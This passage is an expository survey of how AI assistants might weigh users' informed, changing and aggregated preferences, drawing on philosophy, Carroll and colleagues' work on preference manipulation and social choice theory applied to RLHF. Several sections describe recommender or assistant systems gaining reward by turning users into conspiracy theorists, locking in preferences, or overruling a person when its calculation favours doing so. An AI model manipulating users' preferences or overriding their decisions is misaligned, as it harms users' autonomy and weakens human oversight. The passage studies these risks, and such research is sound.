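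The order in which an adviser learns about possible lives may also affect her judgements. Suppose she lives through each life in turn and remembers the earlier ones. After years as a hermit she might find a city unbearable, but if she started in the city she might find the hermit's life lonely. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, but then her judgements at different times may conflict. Don Loeb, who largely agreed with Sobel, also worried that a person's judgements would keep changing as more information came in.

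There are several replies to these objections:

- Norlin points out that they apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. An account that asks only for what the person is capable of knowing may escape them.
- The writer Gwern, in the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, argues that Sobel's objections assume that an idealising procedure must never make a mistake. Any moral system could go wrong in some situation, so this is too much to ask.
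- A commenter on the post suggests that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, neither life is better for that person. An account of what is good for people doesn't have to rank every pair of lives.

These replies are good enough for most of what an assistant does, because a decision such as choosing a medicine doesn't require anyone to experience several different lives. But accepting them means giving up the claim that there is always one thing a person would want if they knew more. Someone deciding whether to have a child may get different answers depending on which experiences they imagine and in what order, so more information may not produce a single corrected preference for an assistant to serve.

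### Advice the person would reject

Even a clear informed preference may not matter to the actual person. Rosati argued that what is good for people must connect with what they care about. In an example that Norlin discusses, a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. A fully informed version of her understands how much this hurts them and wants her to stop. But if the actual woman lacks empathy, she may not care what her informed self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order it merely because an imaginary version of them loves it.

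In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Beaulieu replies that people are already motivated partly by their ideals about what kind of person to be. If the woman would like to be kinder, the adviser is appealing to something she cares about. This reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

Williams accepts this limit. He considers a person who needs medicine. Unlike Ron, who wants to recover, this person consistently denies any interest in being healthy. We would usually suspect that he wants to be well at some level. But if he really doesn't, and neither correcting his beliefs nor further thought would change this, Williams thinks he has no reason of this kind to take the medicine.

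Shemmer describes a person whose fully informed self has a religious conversion. The facts permit the conversion but don't require it. The converted self wants the actual person to convert, but the actual person has no good reason to. We could require the informed self to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the account was supposed to define.

Shemmer instead requires that the advice be justifiable in principle to the actual person, if necessary through someone they have good reason to trust. Medicine A passes this test because Ron can trust a doctor's reading of a lab report he doesn't understand, but the conversion fails it. Shemmer concludes that, with this restriction, the account no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being. That is a serious problem for a definition of well-being, but much less so for an assistant that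 only needs a rule about when to give advice.

### Long and short extrapolations

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious correction, called coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that a powerful AI system act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

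His simplest example resembles the petrol case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper should give him box B. Longer extrapolations are riskier, and Yudkowsky named three ways they can go wrong:

- Spread: the result is hard to predict.
- Muddle: the result contradicts itself.
- Distance: it would be hard to explain the result to the present person.

Gwern notes in *Against utilitarianism* that the objections to full-information accounts may apply here too. If what people would want depends on the order in which they learn things, the system's designers have to choose an order. A commenter replies that coherent extrapolated volition uses the imagined people to decide which ethical theory to follow, not to define how good a life is. That avoids comparing whole lives, but people's views about ethics could also depend on the order of learning.

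Stuart Armstrong has suggested a much shorter extrapolation. People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but a friend's question or an email can bring others to mind. An AI system could estimate how someone would react to such a prompt if it were the first they received that week, without sending it. Limiting the number of prompts and the time period is meant to keep the system from reshaping the person's views. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are questions about issues the person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

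Ron could similarly be asked which medicine he would take if a lab put B's chance of failing at 90%. He can answer that without becoming a different person. But people's answers depend on the wording and timing, and a question may create a preference where there was none. Armstrong accepts that both will happen, but expects the answers to contain a lot of information. One question is also unlikely to correct a mistake that took years to form.

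### Beliefs that are part of what people value

Replacing someone's probabilities assumes that how much they value each outcome doesn't depend on what they believe. This assumption is often false for religious commitments. Suppose a woman has saved for a pilgrimage that is worth 10 to her as a believer. Without her faith, it would be an expensive trip worth −3. Staying at home is worth 0 either way.

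An assistant that thinks her religion is probably false can evaluate the trip for her as she is, faith included, and conclude that she should go, or evaluate it as she would if she shared the assistant's probabilities, and conclude that she should stay at home. Both calculations can use the same probability that the religion is true, so the assistant can't choose between them by getting better evidence on that question. Advice based on the second calculation would also fail Shemmer's test unless the assistant could justify it to someone she has good reason to trust.

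Harsanyi would let a religious person's informed preferences decide. He thinks people want real love and success rather than an illusion of them, and would usually give less weight to pleasures that depend on false information. But if being informed means losing her faith, her informed self may be a poor judge of the value of having it.

A preference can also outlast the belief that produced it. In one of Harsanyi's examples, an engineering student studies mathematics because it is useful and then comes to enjoy it for its own sake. Suppose he later learns that software can do all the calculations he will need. An assistant that still treated mathematics as only a means to his career would drop it from his timetable, even though he now enjoys it.

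### When the helper is wrong

The helper's probabilities may be worse than the person's. If Ron's 20% was right and his doctor's 90% was wrong, taking A leaves him 8 worse off. If the doctor was right, it leaves him 6 better off. Assuming one of them is right, following the doctor is better on average if the chance that it is the doctor is above 8/14, or about 57%. But a helper usually has to estimate its own reliability, and an overconfident one may put this chance above 57% when it is actually lower.

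In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a person about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn them, Mill thought it acceptable to pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, he thought others should warn the person and let them decide. An AI assistant that talks to its user almost always has time to give a warning.

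In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse when an assistant has an incentive to let a person overrule it. The assistant can act, do nothing, or let the person approve or block its decision. They prove that the assistant will always let a fully rational person approve or block its decision. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, it will do so only if it models its own uncertainty about what the person wants.

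For example, suppose an assistant accepts the doctor's 90% and is certain that Ron would be better off with A by 6. Letting him decide can only lose value, because he might wrongly refuse A. Now suppose the assistant assigns a 20% chance that A's side effects would lower its value to him by 16 instead of 2, perhaps because he once reacted badly to a similar drug. If the side effects were that bad, A would be worse than B by 8. Ron knows whether they would be, but even after hearing the evidence he chooses wrongly 20% of the time.

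- If the assistant decides on A, the expected gain over B is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2.
- If Ron decides, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.52.

The assistant should therefore let Ron decide. If he chose wrongly 30% of the time, his decision would be worth only 2.88, and by this calculation the assistant would do better to overrule him. Uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it.

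Benavoli and colleagues study uncertainty about utility. Their assistant learns a single score for each act. Like a Bradley-Terry score, this score doesn't separate beliefs from tastes, so the assistant couldn't replace Ron's probabilities while keeping his utility.

They also show that people who have to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different days, which can make them look irrational. For example, someone indifferent between two kidney patients might do this.

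Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to match its user's preferences. Pharmacists already have such standards. A good pharmacist who saw Ron's lab results would tell him what the lab had found and ask which medicine he wanted, rather than hand over B without comment or quietly give him A.

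## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

An assistant that corrected every false belief would still have to deal with people whose final preferences change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes several of them:

- Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost that wish completely and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place.
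- Erik can pay his pension scheme an extra £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it then.
- Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.
- Aneri is choosing between a job in conservation, which suits her, and one in the police, which would frustrate her. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her very well.

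### Present, past and future preferences

The simplest rule is to act only on present preferences. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that nobody can judge a life from outside time, because every judgement comes from the perspective of a particular moment. If so, we can only decide from the present perspective. The rule works well for Blandine, who should study physics.

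It seems to give the wrong answer for Erik, who loves theme parks now. A defender can reply that what he wants now is to enjoy himself at ninety, so he should turn the offer down. This reply depends on a distinction that Bykvist (2007) draws in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* between ideals and wants that are conditional on their own persistence. A person with a conditional want wants the thing only if they will still want it when they get it. Someone with the ideal of being honest in the future wants this even if they will by then have stopped caring about honesty.

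Fernando's wish to give to charity is an ideal of this kind, so his present preferences favour binding his older self. Parfit gave a sharper version of this case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman who will inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. When he is older, he asks her to revoke it. His wife is in much the same position as Alice's assistant when Alice orders fast food.

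Should past preferences count once a person has lost them? Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If he has no interest in roller coasters at fifty, it would be absurd for him to go because of that decision. But the boy presumably wanted to go only if he still liked them. Blandine's past wish to be a musician was closer to an ideal, because it came from valuing the emotional side of life. People sometimes feel bound by ideals they no longer hold, as they do by promises. Even so, it would be strange to insist that she join a band she doesn't want to be in.

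We could also count preferences from every time in a person's life. A person's discomfort at seventy will be as real as their discomfort today, which is a good reason not to favour the present. Remote selves might still deserve less weight. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) connects moral claims to different views of personal identity, including the view that identity is a matter of degree. On that view, a person at ninety may be only loosely connected to who they are now.

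If Blandine counts only her preferences from past years, the total favors music. If she also counts those from future years, it probably favors physics, unless joining the band would revive her old ambition, in which case the total depends on what she chooses.

### Lives that produce their own preferences

Bykvist describes someone who will want to be single if they marry and married if they stay single. In another of his cases, two apparently safe principles contradict each other. The numbers represent how a person would feel about two lives, where a positive number means she favours the life and zero means she is indifferent to it.

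| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, so it seems life 1 must be better for her. But it also seems a life is good for someone if they are in favour of it while leading it. By that standard, life 2 is good for her and life 1 isn't, so life 1 can't be better.

In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist holds that which of two lives is better for a person depends on how she would feel about each while leading it, not on her preferences between them. McKerlie (2007) agrees with this general solution, which he describes as creating whichever future self will be better off. On this view, Aneri should join the police if the job would suit her future self even slightly better than conservation suits her now.

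This is reasonable advice for someone planning their own life, but it is riskier as an instruction to an AI system, which could follow it by changing people's preferences to whichever are easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues object that it requires trusting the judgement of future selves, which is questionable if someone else has influenced them.

### A weighted sum over selves

Pettigrew suggests that people facing such choices should treat themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves, and decide using their current beliefs and a weighted average of all these selves' utilities.

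Suppose Aneri now scores conservation at 8 and the police at 3, and would score the police at 9 after joining. If she takes the conservation job, her values stay as they are and the average is 8. If she joins the police and her present self has weight w, the average is

3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

Joining the police is better only if w is below 1/6. Someone who cares only about present preferences would set w to 1, and someone who cares only about the resulting life would set it to 0. The formula expresses their disagreement precisely, as a difference in w, but gives no way to choose the right value. Carroll and colleagues add that if she reconsiders the weights at each decision, she may make plans and then abandon them. They also point out that her present score may already include how much she cares about being a contented police officer, in which case the average counts that contentment twice.

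The calculation also assumes that her present and future scores have a common unit. The zero-one rule can provide one by rescaling each self's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only these two jobs to compare, conservation scores 1 and the police job scores w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w, so she should choose conservation if her present self has any weight. The rescaling removes the information that the police job would suit her slightly better.

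Aneri could instead look for two experiences whose difference in value to her will probably stay the same, such as a week with a toothache and a week without one, and use that difference as the unit. Her choices can't confirm that it has stayed the same, because doubling every score leaves her choices unchanged.

L. A. Paul raised a more basic problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Someone who has never been a parent may be unable to know what it will be like, and becoming one may change what they value, so they have no reliable score for their future self to include in the average. An assistant might know how satisfied thousands of new parents say they are, but parenthood has already changed those people. Someone deciding whether to have a child may reasonably wonder whether they want to become a person who would give such an answer.

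### Bob and the conspiracy content

An AI system that influences its users can affect which future selves they become. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob scores each step at −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and at 10 if it leaves him alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the same steps at 100 and −100, respectively.

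If the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, the original Bob scores the first exposure, and the conspiracy theorist he becomes scores all the later ones.

| Number of steps | Always show the material | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 |
| 10 | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob pays from the third step, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

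The result depends on comparing the two Bobs' scores. Under the zero-one rule, showing the material scores 0 on the first step and 1 on each later step, while leaving him alone scores 1 on every step. Leaving him alone therefore always totals 1 more, however many steps ahead the system plans.

Bob also cannot protect himself by reporting stronger feelings. If the original Bob reported his objection as −1,000, the conspiracy theorist could report stronger approval in response. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the exaggeration would never end.

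They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even for times when she is tired. Diana's scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only their scores can treat them differently.

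### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give such a system.

| Objective | Formula in words | Why it seems right | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Add up the steps, each scored by the person as they are at that step | That person is the one living through it | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Add up the steps, all scored by the person as they are at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it can pay to manipulate Bob even in a single step |
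| Initial reward | Add up the steps, all scored by the person as they were at the start | Changing the person can't change the scoring | It can lock preferences in, and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system | People can still develop in their own way | It doesn't help people improve on that development, and may still change them |
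| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop as they would without the system | It prevents influence entirely | There may be almost nothing useful left to do |
| Myopic reward | Maximise only the next step's score, given by the person as they are now | The system has no reason to plan changes for later | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
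| Privileged reward | Add up the steps, all scored by one chosen set of preferences | It works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and serving these preferences may lead the person away from them |
| ParetoUD | Act only if every version of the person that could come about finds the result at least as good as inaction; among such policies, pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another | No version of the person is worse off | Inaction may be the only option left |

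Existing methods resemble several of these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks with reinforcement learning is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the labeller judges the answer after reading it. It resembles myopic reward if each whole answer counts as a step. Learning a user's preferences once and then using them to train a chatbot for long conversations would be close to initial reward. These matches rely on simplifying assumptions, since real training data mix judgements from different people in different states of mind. The system may therefore optimise a combination of preferences that nobody chose.

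### The poet and lock-in

Initial reward removes one incentive for manipulation, because a system can't improve its score by changing the preferences it is scored by, but it can still lead the system to change people. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant can motivate him to do so. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life, and his real-time score will be −10 at every step.

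The original Derek wants to be a poet, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. His preferences change as a side effect of getting what he wanted; changing them is not a goal of the assistant. The table shows the outcome of each objective for Derek and Bob when both start in their original state and the system plans at least three steps ahead (except under myopic reward).

| Objective | Show Bob the conspiracy content? | Push Derek to be a poet? |
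|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | No |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No |
| Myopic reward | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Only if the conspiracy theorist's preferences are the chosen ones | Only if the ambitious Derek's preferences are the chosen ones |
| ParetoUD | No | No |

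Final reward produces an especially odd plan for Derek. The assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. At that point he regains his old ambition, so he approves of all the years he spent writing, even though he hated the work at the time.

Optimizing for initial reward can also prevent people from changing when they otherwise would. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy material. If he loses interest anyway, it will try to revive it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same material.

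*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a milder form of lock-in, in which an assistant's outdated picture of a person pulls them back towards their old values. If circumstances change at a steady rate and the person gradually adapts to them, they end up behind by

(α + λ) / (λ · w) steps,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the paper's default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the person is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24.

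The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of them doesn't depend on α, so measuring that gap wouldn't show how much the assistant is holding the user back. The model assumes that at any time some set of values best fits the circumstances, and that adapting to those values is good. This would be a poor assumption in a society that is becoming more cruel.

### How far ahead the system plans

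Bob's example suggests that systems should plan only a short way ahead. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time to gain reward from influence. For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause a change in preferences if the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it. Any loss of reward from causing the change is temporary, so the gains over enough later steps outweigh it. The proof assumes that there are two possible sets of preferences, that each action has only one possible outcome, and that the change is irreversible.

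Short horizons have the opposite problem of missing long-term harms. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Looking further ahead may prevent this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn that making users addicted increases its reward.

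In some cases, influencing the person is worthwhile only over horizons of medium length. In another of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Number of steps | Influence | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
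| 16 | 15 | 16 |

A system that plans 6 to 15 steps ahead will influence the person, but one with a shorter or longer horizon won't, so a designer who tested only a very short and a very long horizon would miss the problem.

### Letting every version of the person object

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the objectives. It also avoids comparing scores between selves, since each version of the person compares the system's policy with inaction only on their own scale. The original Bob would object to the conspiracy content, so the system leaves him alone.

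The tired Diana objects to the nudges, so the system leaves her alone too. In four of Carroll and colleagues' five main examples, the rule leads to inaction or to whatever the system does by default. Kanwal and Tran think this would often happen in practice. Any version of the person that the system could bring about gets a veto, including versions that nobody wants to exist. If the original Bob asked for help checking his sources, the conspiracy theorist he might become could block that help.

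Inaction can also be hard to define. A recommender system has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of ordinary news as the default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

The rule isn't always safe when it does allow action. In the remaining example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day instead of one. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the system can get him to two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. ParetoUD allows this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. The anxious Charlie dislikes his anxiety, but he counts it equally against drinking one unit and drinking two, so it doesn't affect which he prefers. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

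Unanimity can also conflict with a person's well-being as Bykvist understands it. In his table of two lives, both versions of the woman prefer life 1. If she would lead life 1 without help, the unanimity rule would leave her in it, even though she is indifferent to that life and would have been glad of life 2.

### What makes a change legitimate

Bob and Diana have the same scores, so any difference between the two cases must come from how their preferences change. Four considerations seem relevant.

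One way to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences is to look at the evidence behind the change. Bob's preferences change because he comes to believe false claims, while Diana's change because she finds out how she feels after exercise. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it doesn't cover every case. Someone who grows to love jazz hasn't necessarily learned any new facts, and a system could mislead people by showing them only the true facts that suit its purpose.

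Another test is whether the person approves on reflection. *'As Judged By Themselves'* (2019), by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, raises a problem for applying this test to nudges. Pettigrew explains that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Similarly, the conspiracy theorist Bob became approves of what the system did to him.

Later approval can mislead even when nobody has been manipulated. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, while a child she conceives in three months will be at no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

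Consent avoids this problem because it comes before the change. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows that spending time with his friend Gail will make him do so. If he asked an assistant to encourage him to see her, he would have chosen its influence. Diana could likewise tell her trainer in advance to ignore her protests. But people can't give informed consent to becoming someone whose outlook they can't imagine, which is Paul's problem again, and nobody could approve in advance every small effect of an assistant they use all day.

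The last consideration is manipulation. Designers can test for it by asking whether the influence would still work if the system explained what it was doing and why. Diana's trainer could say that it is nudging her because she usually feels better after exercise. A system that told Charlie it was exaggerating the danger of dehydration would probably fail to make him drink more. The test is imperfect, since advertising often works on people who know exactly what it is for, but designers can apply it without deciding which preferences are best. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy, so designers have no established theory to use.

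### Adaptive preferences

A preference can be suspect even if no AI system has influenced it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. He objects to how the fox's preference forms, because being unable to reach the grapes changes the fox's taste without the fox noticing. Someone who deliberately learns to be content with what they can have isn't making the same mistake.

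Martha Nussbaum is more concerned that people can come to accept bad conditions. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and did not see their situation as unhealthy until a government programme gave them information. Nussbaum argues that their lack of complaint didn't make the situation acceptable. She judges people's circumstances by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as living in good health. This protects people who have learned to expect little, but it gives whoever writes the list authority over people who sincerely disagree with it.

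Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against assuming that deprived people can't think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may be choosing the best of her bad options. Khader treats a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. The last condition suggests improving people's options and asking them again instead of overruling them.

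If people have learned to ask for little, an assistant that serves their initial preferences would give them little. Natural shifts reward has a similar fault, because its standard is how a person's preferences would develop in their environment without the system, even if that environment is unjust. Comparing an AI system's influence with inaction helps to detect manipulation, but it assumes that people's lives without the system are a fair standard.

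### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, and that designers should regulate this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose that a system improve its best estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints. One is the limit on conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving and a value. The others are:

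- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person shouldn't wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: the person's expected preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would be under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences shouldn't be expected to grow.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

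The baseline for bounded influence can vary. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor's influence, because the pupil is meant to learn something.

These constraints can distinguish cases that Bob's and Diana's scores can't. The conspiracy theorist endorses what happened to him, but epistemic integrity rules it out because his beliefs have become less accurate. Derek has no false beliefs about poetry, and the assistant may change him slowly, but reflective endorsement rules out the change because he would later regret it. Diana's trainer can satisfy all the constraints if it is honest and her preferences don't shift too far.

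The difficult case is a system that slowly changes someone without deceiving them and leaves them content. Kanwal and Tran worry that recommender systems could shorten people's attention spans by showing them more and more short, stimulating videos. A keen reader might lose interest in books this way and not mind. Only bounded influence and perhaps empowerment would then count against the change, and Kanwal and Tran leave others to decide how much change to permit.

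Kanwal and Tran's formula for influence can also miss some changes because it compares average preferences. If an assistant had an even chance of making someone much more religious or much less religious, the average might not change. A designer could fix this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes. Kanwal and Tran note that a baseline without intervention isn't suitable where a person's existing path involves discrimination, addiction or violence. Nobody has yet tested the five constraints on a real system.

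### Measured influence

To measure influence, researchers need to know how people would have changed without the system, and random assignment is the most reliable way to find out. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites three studies of language models:

- Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write with the help of a model that favoured one side of a policy question. In this randomised experiment, the model shifted the writers' own views.
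- Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person.
- Costello and colleagues (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it briefly with an AI system. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

The Costello study is the reverse of Bob's example. The system's effect on people counts as influence by the same definition, but it passes the test of evidence if what the system told them was true.

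Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment closer to Carroll and colleagues' comparison with inaction. Before the 2018 US elections, researchers randomly chose some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. These users followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Deactivating an account removes everything Facebook offers, including contact with friends there, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm.

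All four studies measured opinions, beliefs or well-being, which can change while final preferences stay the same. To test whether assistants change final preferences, researchers could randomly give some people an assistant for a year and regularly ask everyone what they care about, what results they expect from different choices, and whether they welcome how they have changed.

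## Combining the preferences of many people

After a developer has settled which preferences should count for each user, they still have to combine those preferences into one policy if everyone gets the same assistant. A procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that RLHF also applies an aggregation rule. The rule depends on how developers fit the reward model, so they may not notice that they have chosen one.

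### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is an obvious candidate, but it can go round in circles. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which three people rank three colours:

- Ana: red, blue, green
- Bob: green, red, blue
- Carla: blue, green, red

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The majority's preferences are therefore not transitive, even though each person's ranking is.

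Kenneth Arrow's theorem, first published in 1950, shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. It concerns rules that turn a finite number of people's rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking. In its standard form it has four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It satisfies the Pareto principle, so if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
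- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions.

A designer therefore has to give something up. Majority voting meets the four conditions but doesn't always produce a transitive ranking. Another option is to consider only questions on which people's rankings have a convenient structure. For example, if people differ only in how long they like answers to be, and like an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority voting produces no cycles and the median ideal length wins. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use the strength of people's preferences, provided that these strengths can be compared between people.

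### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 starts from utilities instead of rankings. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

apart from an added constant. If the group must also follow any preference that some people have and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive. Everyone has to accept the same probabilities, because the result can fail when people's beliefs differ.

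The theorem rules out some ideas about fairness. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and getting it is worth 1 to either of them. With equal weights, giving it to the first patient, giving it to the second and tossing a coin all have a total expected utility of 1. A hospital that strictly prefers the coin toss violates independence. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a hospital may be reasonable, since the coin gives both patients a chance. A defender of the theorem can reply that fair treatment is part of the outcome and belongs in the patients' utilities.

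A further limitation is that the utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles, and the theorem doesn't show that these utilities measure how well off people are. It also doesn't determine the weights.

### Why sums need comparable units

Suppose two users disagree about what an assistant should do when someone orders food after telling it to refuse such orders. Alice wants it to refuse, or at least to delay. Ben wants his food and doesn't mind a warning. The last three rows combine their utilities in different ways.

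| | Refuse | Delay for an hour | Warn, then order | Order at once | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 | |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | |
| Sum as measured | 20 | 10 | 7 | 5 | Refuse |
| Sum after equalising ranges | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | Warn, then order |
| Sum after equalising variances | 2.54 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2 | Refuse |

The first sum is meaningless, because multiplying Ben's utilities by ten would not change his preferences but would give the warning the higher total, 52 to 20.

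Equalising ranges is the same as the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Equalising variances means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 7.87 for Alice and 2.5 for Ben. Ben's utilities are all at one extreme or the other, so his standard deviation is large for his range. Equalising variances therefore gives his preferences less weight relative to Alice's than equalising ranges does, and this changes the winner.

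Both methods make people's influence equal in some sense, but neither measures how much the decision matters to them. The range method also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the developer drops the option of ordering at once, the warning becomes Alice's worst option, so its total falls to 1 and it ties with refusing.

### What pooled RLHF computes

Standard RLHF pools many people's comparisons and fits one score to each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways that aren't in the reward model's input, these scores rank answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

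Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case of unlimited data and a separate score for every answer:

1. When the Bradley-Terry loss is as low as possible, a small change in any answer's score no longer reduces it.
2. This happens only when each answer's average predicted win rate against the other answers equals its actual average win rate.
3. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so answers that win more often get higher scores.
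4. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C and another 49 rank them B, C, A, and all 100 compare every pair equally often.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| Borda count | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| Share of comparisons won | 51% | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| Bradley-Terry score | 0 | 0.71 | −0.80 |

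A majority ranks A first, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 67% of people prefer B to A, although only 49% do. The model overstates B's support because B always beats C, and a single set of scores can't fit all three win rates.

This result isn't obviously wrong. Nobody ranks B last, whereas 49 people rank A last. If the 51 are nearly indifferent between A and B, B is probably better on average.

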